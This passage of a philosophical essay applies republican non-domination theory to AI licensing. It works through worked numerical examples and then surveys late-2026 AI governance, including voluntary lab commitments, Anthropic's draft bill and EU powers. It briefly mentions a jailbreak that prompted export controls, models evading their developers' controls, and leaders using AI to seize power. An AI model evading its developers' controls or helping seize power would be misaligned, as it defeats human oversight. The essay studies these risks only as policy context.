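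He was much firmer about basic democratic rights. He would make the rights to vote, stand for office and contest political decisions impossible to amend. If a country voted to take the vote away from women, he would condemn the decision even if the women fully consented. He thinks philosophers can speak with some authority here because they are saying what shared control of government requires, whereas on most other matters they have only the authority of one citizen among many.

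Licensing developers looks like one of those other matters, which a people could decide either way. But if the commissioners could stop a newspaper from training a model to search government records, they could make it harder for people to contest what the government does. Pettit's view supports a fixed objection to that use of the power, whatever the voters think, but not to licences in general.

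### Refusing to trade one person's freedom for another's

Ruth might object instead that the bill burdens some people for the sake of others' freedom. Pettit, who wants adequate and equal security for each person, quotes Cicero's remark that if liberty "isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit adds that we should care about the good of actual people, now and in the future, rather than an abstract quantity of good. If a company's customers become freer, that is good for them but doesn't make Lin any better off.

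Suppose the original bill would free ten thousand people from a company that can close their accounts on a whim, but would leave two hundred engineers unable to plan their working lives without the commissioners' goodwill. Someone who added up the effects might decide that the customers' gain outweighed the engineers' loss. If one person's freedom can't justify another's domination, the engineers' complaint is just as strong however many customers gain.

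The customers can make the same objection. If the legislature rejects the bill, they stay at the company's mercy, and the engineers' freedom doesn't make up for that. A ban on offsetting rules out both choices, so Ruth would need a further principle to decide between them, such as putting the worst-off first.

The ban is much more useful when there is a third option. If the five-day halt protected the customers nearly as well and gave the engineers an appeal, neither group would have to lose out for the other's sake. The legislature could not justify passing the original bill, even if the analyst found its total slightly better.

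Pettit expects few conflicts of this kind for anyone who promotes respect. He thinks maximising people's enjoyment of respect as equals would fail to treat them as separate and equal "only in the most perverse and fanciful circumstances". Elsewhere in the same paper, he points out that it would be hard to make a crowd respectful by being disrespectful yourself, since you would have to change their attitudes as well as their behaviour.

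That point doesn't apply well to domination, because a law can end domination without changing anyone's attitude. An official could realistically free five farm workers from their landlord by detaining one witness. Republicans who want to forbid such trades should say so explicitly rather than count on them being rare.

Ruth also has to remember that this argument protects people, not firms. If a halt costs a large company some money but leaves its staff secure in their jobs and free to speak, nobody falls below an adequate level of security. But the government couldn't answer her by putting everyone equally at the commissioners' mercy, because security has to be adequate as well as equal.

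Her objection therefore does not depend on totals, as long as some alternative would leave everyone adequately secure. She still needs evidence about how each group would fare under each bill. She does not object to a licensing system that leaves everyone adequately secure.

### Distrusting the people who make the estimates

So far Ruth has taken the analyst's figures at face value. But the commissioners would gain power from the bill, so they have a motive to find danger, and a company in the middle of an expensive run has a motive to find none. The analyst may hope to work for either.

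In the essay that Pettit answered in Cato Unbound, Jason Brennan and Schmidtz wrote that anyone who receives an official power to do something will pay lip service to doing it, then use the power "for purposes of his or her own". Pettit shares some of this suspicion. He holds that institutions should be able to survive corrupt officials and other bad conditions, even fairly improbable ones, because people can become disenchanted or disorderly when institutions fail.

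Pettit cites David Hume's maxim that anyone designing the checks in a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave. He thinks this may go too far, since institutions built for knaves can discourage people who want to serve the public. If the commissioners had to account for every phone call, some of the best engineers would refuse the job. But he agrees that a design shouldn't depend on finding virtuous officials.

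Ruth should therefore ask what a bad commissioner could do with the bill. He could threaten to halt any company's run unless it hired his friends under the original version, but under the revised one he could threaten only companies whose models had failed a published test, and the halt could last only five days unless a court agreed with him. These differences don't depend on this month's estimate of which company is ahead.

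She has a further reason for caution if the legislature would find it hard to take the power back. The commissioners could pressure companies that wanted repeal, and companies they had favoured might defend the system.

Suppose Ruth could score domination in points. She thinks the original bill has a 60 per cent chance of reducing domination by ten points a year and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by ten points a year. The expected reduction is two points a year, or twenty over ten years, so the bill looks worth passing.

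But suppose a neighbouring country has just passed a similar law, so in a year everyone will know which it is. If Ruth waits, and votes for the bill only if the neighbour's law has worked, she expects to gain nothing in the first year and six points in each of the next nine, for a total of fifty-four. If the bill is irreversible, she should wait, even though passing it now would probably do some good.

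If the legislature could easily repeal the licensing law, passing it at once would be slightly better still. The promoter would expect two points in the first year and fifty-four afterwards. This suggests that legislators who fear being unable to repeal a licensing power should first consider one that expires after a year unless they vote to renew it.

Delay can also have irreversible effects. If the company finishes its model during that year and its customers can no longer manage without it, the legislature may be too late to help them. Ruth has to judge which mistake would be harder to correct.

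Distrust gives her reason to discount particular estimates, including estimates of totals, before she reads them, so her objection doesn't depend on them. But she still relies on evidence about how officials have behaved with similar powers and how often legislatures have taken such powers back. To be consistent, she should also apply Hume's advice to the company's executives, who will judge the danger of their own model if nobody outside the company can halt a run.

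Distrust is the only one of Ruth's arguments that could count against licensing itself. If every licensing body ended up serving the largest companies, however carefully the legislature had designed it, published criteria and five-day limits would make little difference, and Ruth could reasonably oppose the bound Authority as well as the halt power. To show that this happens, she would need a long record of what happened when governments licensed drugs, aircraft and banks, and some reason to expect the same with AI. She would need far less evidence to show that the commissioners' orders should be open to appeal.

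## Measuring and comparing domination

Ruth's analyst kept telling her whether the halt power would reduce domination overall, but she never asked how he calculated the total. Anyone who treats non-domination as a goal has to ask this in order to compare one developer at the mercy of a regulator with ten thousand customers at the mercy of a company.

Domination has no agreed unit of measurement. But republicans and their critics have said a good deal about what makes it greater or smaller, which is often enough for a rough comparison.

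### What a total would have to count

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, finds several factors in Pettit's books that affect how substantial a person's domination is, including how many areas of her life another agent can interfere in, how easily it can do so, and how important the affected choices are. Lovett adds how much she would lose by leaving. Cotton, in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, explains that Lovett thinks one agent dominates another only if they have a social relationship, the weaker one depends on it because she would lose too much by leaving, and the stronger one has arbitrary power. On this view, an employee with a private fortune may spend all day trying to please her boss, but he doesn't dominate her, because she can afford to quit.

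Since domination disappears if either the dependency or the arbitrary power does, it makes sense to multiply the two. Suppose an employer's power to sack a worker scores 0.8, on a scale from 0 (fully controlled) to 1 (wholly uncontrolled), and her dependency, measured by how much she would lose by leaving, scores 0.5. Her domination is then 0.4. A right to appeal against dismissal might halve the first score, and a generous unemployment benefit might halve the second. Either change alone would reduce her domination to 0.2.

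Cotton counts this sort of tie against Lovett, who recommends an unconditional basic income so that workers can always leave a domineering boss. Cotton argues that banning the contracts that let bosses domineer would reduce domination just as well, so we need another value, such as equality, to choose between the two policies. That seems right, but the multiplication is still informative about licensing. An unhappy customer of one AI company can often move to another. A developer can't apply to a rival licensing authority unless she emigrates, so her difficulty of leaving is close to 1, and only effective control over the commissioners can lower her score.

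What someone would lose by leaving is harder to score than this suggests. In a perfectly competitive labour market, workers could leave any employer without loss, and Cotton points out that on Lovett's account there would then be no domination in the workplace. Yet every employer might offer the same harsh terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, labour republicans complained that workers who owned no land or tools had to work for some boss or other. Lovett and Pettit would say that such a system lets particular bosses dominate people but does not itself dominate anybody. Someone who needs an AI model for her work, and can choose among three companies with identical terms, is in much the same position as those workers. An analyst should record what she would lose by giving up all three, as well as what she would lose by leaving any one of them.

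Lovett's requirement of a social relationship, in which people have to take account of one another, also causes problems. Cotton imagines a factory owner who pollutes a neighbouring farm to drive the farmer out, and who would do so despite any plea, threat or payment. On Cotton's reading of Lovett, the two therefore have no social relationship, so the owner doesn't dominate the farmer. Pettit's definition would count the owner's power as domination, because he can interfere at will. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* also rejects Lovett's requirement, and treats having to watch a powerful person's moods as a common symptom of domination rather than part of it. A measure looks better without the requirement, because a company could otherwise lower its score by ignoring every complaint.

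Pettit and Lovett also disagree about what counts as control, and the philosopher Christopher McMahon thinks Pettit's kind of answer leaves nothing to measure. Pettit (2006) sets out McMahon's objection in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*. If the right procedure is enough to make a decision non-arbitrary, then every decision it produces promotes non-domination, and a government can't use the ideal to choose among them. McMahon has a point about the state's own power, since two licensing laws that a legislature adopted in the same fair way might get the same score. But the laws could still leave companies with very different amounts of power over their customers, and an analyst could compare those.

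An analyst also has to weight the choices. Pettit would give most weight to the basic liberties, which he says vary with technology and culture. If nearly every job came to require an AI system, a company's power to close someone's account would threaten her choice of work, and it should weigh far more than a power to cut off her games. The protection people need varies too. Moen (2023), in *Republicanism as critique of liberalism*, notes that, for Pettit, what it takes to pass the eyeball test differs between societies. So an analyst can't assume that the same law deserves the same score in two countries, or in one country in two different decades.

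Pettit applies freedom to choices, to persons and to whole societies. Counting dominated choices can give a different result from counting unfree people. Suppose that in one town ten people are each dominated in one choice out of ten, and in another town one person is dominated in all ten choices while nine people are dominated in none. Each town contains ten dominated choices. If being dominated in one choice isn't enough to make somebody afraid to face her neighbours, the first town has no unfree people and the second has one. If each person's dominated choice is what to say in public, because her employer has power over it, the first town may have ten unfree people.

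Pettit distinguishes the intensity of non-domination (how well protected people are) from its extent (how many undominated choices they have), and a total of domination can miss changes in extent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his early work held that arbitrary power compromises people's freedom, whereas a lack of means or opportunities merely conditions it. If a flood destroys the only road out of a village, nobody gains power over the villagers, so their domination stays the same. But they have fewer undominated choices, so the extent of their non-domination shrinks. Someone whose only goal is to minimise domination has no reason to rebuild the road unless the villagers' isolation would put them in somebody's power.

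### The charge that only probability matters

If a score for domination only tracked how likely people were to suffer interference, we could measure that likelihood and do without the republican vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to William Paley in 1785. Its best-known defenders today are Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who hold a view called pure negative freedom. *The Republican Dilemma* (Moen 2020) describes this as the view that a person is unfree to do something only if somebody physically prevents it. Carter and Kramer grant that this concept differs from non-domination, but claim that the difference is irrelevant to judging how free people are or deciding which institutions would make them freer.

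They can explain much of what troubles us about slavery, since a master who may do as he likes usually interferes a lot. But as Goldwater points out, this makes a slave only likely to be unfree, whereas Pettit thinks a slave is unfree by definition.

Some invented figures show where the two measures differ. Under the discretionary Authority, the commissioners like Lin, the small developer, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that they will try to shut her down this year, but nothing could stop them if they did. Under the bound Authority, the commissioners loathe her and will certainly try to shut her down, but there is a 99 per cent chance that a court will stop them. Lin's chance of losing her business is 1 per cent in both cases, so Carter and Kramer's measure, applied to that risk alone, would give the same result for both.

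Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, also use probability, but differently. They accept that no protection is perfect, but want protections to make non-interference as probable as possible in every scenario, including one where a powerful agent turns hostile, however unlikely that is. On this approach, the relevant probability is the commissioners' chance of success if they tried to harm Lin, which is 100 per cent under the discretionary Authority and 1 per cent under the bound one. The score for uncontrolled power can then be defined as the chance that an agent would get its way if it wanted to interfere.

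Carter and Kramer could reply that Lin should care only about her overall risk. This is the old argument about the kindly master, which figures can't settle. But the two measures can lead to different policies. Suppose the chance of hostile commissioners is 10 per cent, nobody can stop them, and the government can afford only one reform. Careful recruitment would cut the chance of hostility, and so Lin's overall risk, to 1 per cent. A new court would leave the chance of hostility at 10 per cent but let hostile commissioners succeed only a fifth of the time, for an overall risk of 2 per cent. Someone who wants to minimise interference should choose recruitment, but a republican should choose the court, because recruitment leaves the commissioners' power unchanged.

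Moen argues that Carter's thesis does hold against Pettit, because a state that provides the protection Pettit asks for also promotes pure negative freedom. The new court partly supports this argument, since it cuts Lin's overall risk from 10 per cent to 2, but another reform cuts it further. The measures will usually favour the same institutions, but they will favour different ones when spending on better officials leaves less for better controls.

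Moen thinks republicans can move further from pure negative freedom only by narrowing what they count as a loss of freedom. They could say, for example, that forcing citizens to spend their weekends supervising the commissioners takes away no freedom, because it makes everyone's remaining freedom more secure. Moen objects that a state would then have to shape people's preferences more than a society with many ways of life can tolerate. Republicans who find that unattractive can settle for a measure that usually gives the same results as Carter's. A committee using it would still look at what courts can do before looking at how many applications the commissioners have refused.

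### The charge that everyone dominates everyone

Simpson raises a different objection, that nearly everybody would get the same score, which would make comparison pointless. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, but none of whom could do so alone. In one version, one master is ready to attack the slave and the other two are too kind to join in. Simpson thinks that each of the kind masters plainly dominates the slave, since he would be in trouble if either changed her mind. In the other version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave jointly, because he would still be wise to flatter them and relies on their goodwill.

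But everyone, even a king or a general, lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces. If the three kind masters dominate the slave, it seems that everyone is dominated all the time. Kolodny reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by asking whether you would suffer interference if every other will, including those of companies and states, turned against you, and it seems that you would.

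Republicans can't deny that loose groups have powers of their own, because they want citizens to be able to resist a bad government together, which no citizen could do alone. Simpson also doesn't think it helps to say that governments should keep this kind of domination as low as possible. He argues that a joint attack is always possible, would be easy, and would have serious consequences, and that on Pettit's view it doesn't matter how unlikely it is. If so, every licensing law would leave everybody's score close to 1.

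Lovett and Pettit reply with the case of a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two people who live nearby would be strong enough together to overpower her. But even if two of them want to and would welcome a partner, they can't do it unless each knows that the other is willing, each knows that the other knows, and they have an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society neither will dare to raise the idea, for fear that the other would be appalled. So the two neighbours might come to dominate her, but they don't yet. If they found each other and agreed on a plan, they would be a gang, and nobody denies that gangs can dominate people.

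Lovett and Pettit call a group a "capable team" if its members could act together as soon as they wanted to. An example is the racists in Pettit's café, who each know that the others would back them.

The distinction is useful for judging AI companies. Suppose three companies offer powerful models. No single company can keep Lin from getting access to one, because she could go to a rival, but all three together could shut her out. If each company makes its own decisions and doesn't know what the others would do, they are like the joggers' neighbours. If they share a blacklist and each expects the others to honour it, they are a capable team and already dominate her, even if her name isn't on the list. A legislature could reduce domination by banning the list, without making any of the companies smaller.

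According to Pettit, Kolodny has two answers to this. He doubts that people's ignorance of their joint power counts as the external check that republicans demand, and he thinks the power would probably come to light. Pettit considers the first point irrelevant and accepts the second, which he takes to show only that domination is likely to arise. If an analyst counts likely domination as well as present domination, the exact moment when a group becomes a team is no longer crucial. The slave's three kind masters, for example, don't yet know that they could act together. If there is an even chance that two of them will find out and gain full power over him, his present domination is 0 but his expected domination is 0.5.

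Simpson still has a smaller point, which is that everyone's safety depends partly on other people's virtue. He describes a Dalit, a member of a caste once called untouchable, drawing water from a well in an Indian village where people have lynched Dalits within living memory. Suppose all the villagers have come to reject caste. Simpson thinks that on Pettit's principles they still dominate the Dalit, since only their convictions hold them back. Lovett and Pettit could answer that the villagers would now oppose anyone who tried to start an attack. That is a good answer, but they would do so only because they have become decent people, so the Dalit's safety still depends partly on their virtue.

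The same expectations matter for the state's score. Lovett and Pettit say that people can control a government only if those who protest against its abuses can expect others to back them. They may not expect this where the authorities intimidate people or where hardly anyone cares about politics. So two countries with identical constitutions may deserve different scores. If an AI licensing authority broke its own rules, its power would be less controlled in a country where the developers it wronged expected no one to back them.

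### A world with nobody in it

Lovett's criterion of justice, which BIEN quotes, is to minimize total domination, and the lowest possible total is zero. A society could reach zero by ensuring that nobody dominates anybody, but an empty planet would also have zero domination. The hermit who lowers Lovett's total by avoiding people is a mild case of the same problem.

Someone who promotes people's enjoyment of non-domination has no reason to want an empty world, because it would contain nobody to enjoy non-domination.

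Lovett could fairly point out that his criterion ranks societies and that an empty planet isn't one, but this doesn't help when comparing populated societies of different sizes. Suppose one country has a million people with an average domination of 0.1, for a total of 100,000. Another has a thousand people who are much less free, with an average of 0.5 and a total of 500. Someone who strictly minimises total domination should prefer the second country, and should perhaps welcome a falling birth rate in the first.

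Using the average instead of the total avoids that result, but a country could then improve its score by expelling its most dominated residents. Adding up everyone's non-domination (1 minus their domination) has the opposite fault. The first country would score 900,000, while a country of ten million people living close to slavery, with an average domination of 0.8, would score two million. The best solution is probably to follow Pettit in focusing on actual people, because all these measures rank two laws the same way when roughly the same people would be alive under either.

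AI licensing might not be such a case, because the disasters it is meant to prevent could kill a great many people. A pathogen that killed everyone would end all domination. No republican would consider that an improvement, so a legislator who aims to minimise domination needs either a second value, such as people's lives, or a goal that can be met only if people are alive to enjoy it.

### Two licences in numbers

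Suppose an analyst scores the uncontrolled power in a country from 0, where nobody has any over anyone else, to 1, where somebody has complete uncontrolled power over everybody. The values in this example are assumed, and finding real ones would take evidence about companies and officials.

Without a licence, present domination is 0.30. There is also a 10 per cent chance that one company will take over completely, which would raise the score to 1. (This is domination that might arise, so it counts in proportion to its probability.) The expected total is the present score times the chance that there is no takeover, plus 1 times the chance that there is one:

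0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37

The first version of the licence is badly controlled, like the discretionary Authority, and raises present domination to 0.35, but it makes a takeover less likely. If the chance of a takeover falls to 2 per cent, the expected total is 0.98 × 0.35 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.363, which is slightly better than having no licence. If the chance falls only to 4 per cent, the total is 0.376, which is slightly worse.

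Let p be the chance of a takeover with the licence. The expected total is then 0.35 + 0.65p, which equals 0.37 when p is about 3.1 per cent. Someone who treats non-domination as a goal should vote for the licence if she thinks it would bring the chance of a takeover below this break-even point, and against it otherwise.

In a second version, good checks cut present domination to 0.20. This might happen if every licence barred companies from closing customers' accounts without a reason, and the courts held the commissioners to their published criteria. The expected total is then 0.20 + 0.80p, and the break-even chance of a takeover rises to about 21 per cent. The chance was 10 per cent to begin with, so this licence would reduce total domination even if it doubled that chance.

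A side-constraint on the state's own domination leads to different decisions. If the first licence raises the score because the commissioners have uncontrolled power, the constraint forbids it whether the chance of a takeover is 2 per cent or 4, unless the legislator makes an exception for catastrophes. The constraint allows the second licence if the checks actually control the commissioners.

| Stipulated case | Present domination | Chance of takeover | Expected total | Non-domination as a goal | Constraint on the state |
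|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 0.30 | 10% | 0.37 | The standard to beat | Allows it |
| First licence | 0.35 | 2% | 0.363 | Pass it | Forbids it |
| First licence | 0.35 | 4% | 0.376 | Reject it | Forbids it |
| Second licence | 0.20 | 10% | 0.28 | Pass it | Allows it if the commissioners are under control |

Someone might also count only the domination that exists now. She would reject the first licence because 0.35 is more than 0.30, even if the chance of a takeover without it were 90 per cent, which would put the expected total at 0.93. The constraint also forbids this licence, but for a different reason. If, under a different licence, a badly controlled Authority freed so many customers that present domination fell to 0.25, she would accept it and the constraint would still forbid it. Lovett and Pettit wouldn't ignore the future, since they want social structures to maximise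 the non-domination that people can expect.

The case for the first licence is easily overturned. If the licence raised present domination to 0.36 instead of 0.35, it would lose even with a 2 per cent chance of a takeover, and nobody could measure domination that finely. It would also lose if a takeover were less than total. With a score of 0.6 after a takeover, the expected total without a licence would be only 0.33, and the first licence couldn't get below 0.35 even if it removed the danger entirely. The case for the second licence would still hold after much larger errors. If its present score were 0.30, the same as with no licence, it would still win as long as it made a takeover any less likely.

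The example also leaves out takeovers by the state. Suppose the first licence cuts the chance of a corporate takeover to 2 per cent but creates a separate 2 per cent chance that a later government will use the Authority to dominate everyone. The total chance is then 4 per cent, which makes the licence the worse option, though an analyst who counted only the corporate risk would have advised the legislature to pass it.

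The problem with minimising domination when everyone might die also arises here. Suppose the case without a licence carries an added 1 per cent chance of extinction. If the dead count as undominated, expected total domination falls from 0.37 to about 0.366, so the added risk counts as an improvement. If the analyst instead adds up the non-domination that living people enjoy, the score falls from 0.63 to about 0.624, so the risk counts as a loss.

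### What the single number hides

A present score of 0.20 could mean that everyone in a country has the same small amount to fear. It could also be the average for a hundred people, ninety of them customers of AI companies and ten of them developers, who all had scores of 0.30 before the second licence. The new law stops the companies from closing accounts at will, so the customers' scores fall to 0.15. But the commissioners base their refusals on classified tests that no judge may see, so the developers' scores rise to 0.65.

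The government could truthfully announce that domination had fallen by a third. The law would satisfy Lovett's criterion, which counts each person's domination equally, because the customers' total gains exceed the developers' losses. Pettit would ask whether the ten developers could still look a commissioner in the eye, and at 0.65 they probably couldn't. Although the score is the same 0.20 as before, the constraint would now forbid the law because the commissioners have uncontrolled power over the developers.

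The expected totals also average over very different outcomes. People in the country without a licence would have a score of either 0.30 or, if they were unlucky, 1, rather than the expected 0.37. If a takeover would be harder to reverse than a bad licensing law, a legislator has reason to accept more present domination to prevent one than the expected totals alone would justify.

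## Gathering evidence on who would hold power over frontier AI

The scores in the example of the two licences were invented. To find real ones, an analyst would have to look at how people control frontier AI in late 2026, or propose to control it. The four main arrangements are a few private labs that have made voluntary commitments, a licensing authority, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and a single project run by one or more governments.

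For each arrangement she would ask who could interfere with whom, what stops them, how people could escape, and what domination might follow later.

| Arrangement | Who could interfere with whom | Main checks | Ways to escape | What might follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs under voluntary commitments | Labs with their customers; chip and cloud suppliers with labs | Competition, auditors the labs hire, ordinary law | Switch to another lab | One lab pulls far ahead of the rest |
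| Licensing authority | Officials with developers, and indirectly with users | Published criteria, courts, elections | Developers can move abroad | A later government removes the checks, or large firms gain control of the authority |
| Open-weight models | Attackers with anyone who is poorly defended | Criminal law, the victims' own security | Users can keep their copies; victims can only improve their defences | Developers stop releasing new models |
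| Single project | Its leaders with everyone else | Whatever board, legislature or treaty controls it | Almost none | The leaders use AI to seize power |

There is more evidence about private labs and open models, which already exist, than about American licensing, which exists mainly in bills, or the single project, which exists only in proposals. A comparison could easily set the known faults of the first two against the good intentions behind the others.

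### Private labs under voluntary commitments

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company promised to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to convene the board committee by then. The pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

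An auditor could make it harder for a lab to hide what it does, but would have no power to stop the lab. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord also doesn't say who is qualified to audit. A lab could have its safety controls checked by the firm that designed them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the worst risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the Accord does leave this gap, and two labs could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

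*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as inviting the companies to police themselves. Congress has not imposed a check on them either. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that AI safety was the companies' responsibility, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026). The Accord is so far only a promise, but the White House has been considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

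The labs have sometimes held back voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. These decisions may well have made people safer, but customers couldn't have forced either company to wait and can't stop either from resuming training.

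The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 lab employees asked the US government in July to support an international effort to slow AI development, and that critics replied the industry could in theory stop by itself. The critics are only partly right, because a lab can stop its own work but not its rivals', and stopping alone may give them the lead.

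Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company would stop building AI if it came to believe it couldn't do so safely. He also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 shows who could overrule its management. According to Fortune, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for ninety days.

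The trust may be a useful check on executives who want to put profit first, but it does little for the people subject to Anthropic's power, because they don't choose the trustees and can't remove them. Giving ordinary shareholders more votes wouldn't help much either, since most shareholders aren't at Anthropic's mercy the way a customer who depends on its models might be. This is good evidence about one company, but other labs have different structures.

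Customers' best protection at present is that they can usually move to another lab, though perhaps not one as good. The labs have fewer suppliers to choose from. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Of those three, only Google is among the six companies that signed the Accord.

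These figures show where uncontrolled power might exist, but not how much there is. A cloud company with a third of the market may have signed contracts that stop it from cutting off a lab at will. The three cloud companies would dominate a lab jointly only if they were ready to act together, like the companies with a shared blacklist. To find out, the analyst would have to read the contracts, most of which are private.

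### The state's power without a licence

Public domination should not be scored at zero just because there is no licensing law. In June, for example, export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market. Masnick says on Techdirt that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government. If this account is right, a private company helped prompt the state to act against a firm it partly owned, though officials still made the decision.

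The government may have further powers that it has not used. According to a view published on the AI Futures blog, it could already require American companies to slow frontier development, with essentially no further preparation. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev 2026) describes a scheme under which companies may submit models for government testing up to thirty days before release. A classified threshold determines which models are covered. Even this voluntary scheme gives officials some influence, because a company that knows what happened in June might not feel entirely free to decline.

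This evidence favours licensing in one respect. If officials already have a good deal of uncontrolled power over developers, a licensing law with published criteria and appeals might reduce it, but the law would have to replace the older powers. A government that gained a well-controlled licensing authority and kept its freedom to use export controls would have one more way to stop a developer.

The foreigners whom the June order shut out had no vote on the policy, and most had no practical way to contest it. Hamilton thinks that theorists who focus on national regulation neglect the power that multinational technology companies have across borders. Governments have such power too. A licensing law that the American public controlled perfectly could still leave a researcher in Kenya dependent on officials who aren't accountable to her, and a comparison that counts only Americans would leave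 out that dependence.

### Designs for a licensing authority

Amodei's November plan has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. The newsletter essay *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the details. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release. To pace frontier development, a qualified agency would block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards.

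Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, because the agency could stop a model that posed no imminent danger. A developer would therefore depend on the agency's judgement from the start of its work. Amodei wants a defined administrative process, so that the government doesn't make arbitrary or secretive decisions. That is the right aim for a republican. But to tell whether the agency would resemble the discretionary Authority or the bound one, we would also need to know who sets the capability thresholds, whether a court sees the test results, and how soon the court can rule.

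A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico revealed in October, would give officials much less power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the release, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

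This draft controls officials better than the bound Authority does, because the officials would have to persuade a judge first and a developer wouldn't need to appeal. But the word "imminent" could leave them powerless in serious cases. Suppose tests suggest that releasing a model would create a one in a thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is a thousand deaths, far more than fifty, yet a judge might reasonably find that nothing was imminent.

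The draft would also rely on independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Labs could pay them, but not based on the results. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to please the lab. The lab would have less power over the evaluator if the department chose the evaluator and billed the lab.

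Safety advocates attacked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would have the government license independent verifiers, and says it arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. This complaint is mainly about safety, but making a model harder to stop could also reduce domination if officials had to go to court instead of improvising as they did in June. An analyst should record both effects and not assume that a bill is better for freedom because it is worse for safety, or the reverse.

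Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges Anthropic's draft bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it is clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic has said it will revise the bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft left out some things the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

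In his November essay, Amodei said that federal law should mostly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further. This could expose developers to more domination, since a developer might need to satisfy officials in several states, any of whom could obstruct it. But it could also limit domination by the largest companies. If they captured the federal authority, people in California could still protect themselves through their own legislature.

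The European Commission already has powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Developers don't need its permission to train or release a model, so this isn't quite licensing, but the power to take a model off the market afterwards is similar. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. After four months, it is too early to tell how well those checks work.

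American licensing may take a while. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would also have to survive the president's veto. Londono hopes this will lead to lighter rules.

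Software that ran the tests and applied the pass mark could remove some of an authority's discretion. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own, needs no official to interpret the rules, and isn't affected by hunger or mood. Sparks and Jayaram accept that it might just transmit the will of its creators unless citizens have equal influence over the people in charge. An automatic test would stop a commissioner from failing a developer he disliked. But whoever chose the test would matter more, and if that was a committee of engineers on loan from the largest labs, a small developer would have little reason to feel safer.

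### Regulatory capture and the case for safety

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the body that is supposed to regulate it. Critics of AI licensing use the term both for the fear that large labs will get rules too weak to restrain them and for the fear that those labs will get rules so demanding that smaller rivals can't survive. The same law could do both, but evidence for one fear isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

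Anthropic's draft partly supports the fear that the rules will be weak. As Neely observes, a regulated company tends to set standards it can meet, and the strength of the rules depends heavily on definitions, the burden of proof and who may bring a case. If only the Commerce Department could go to court, people who feared a model would have no way to act when the department was too friendly with the model's developer. On Pettit's account, these people need a share of control as much as the developer does.

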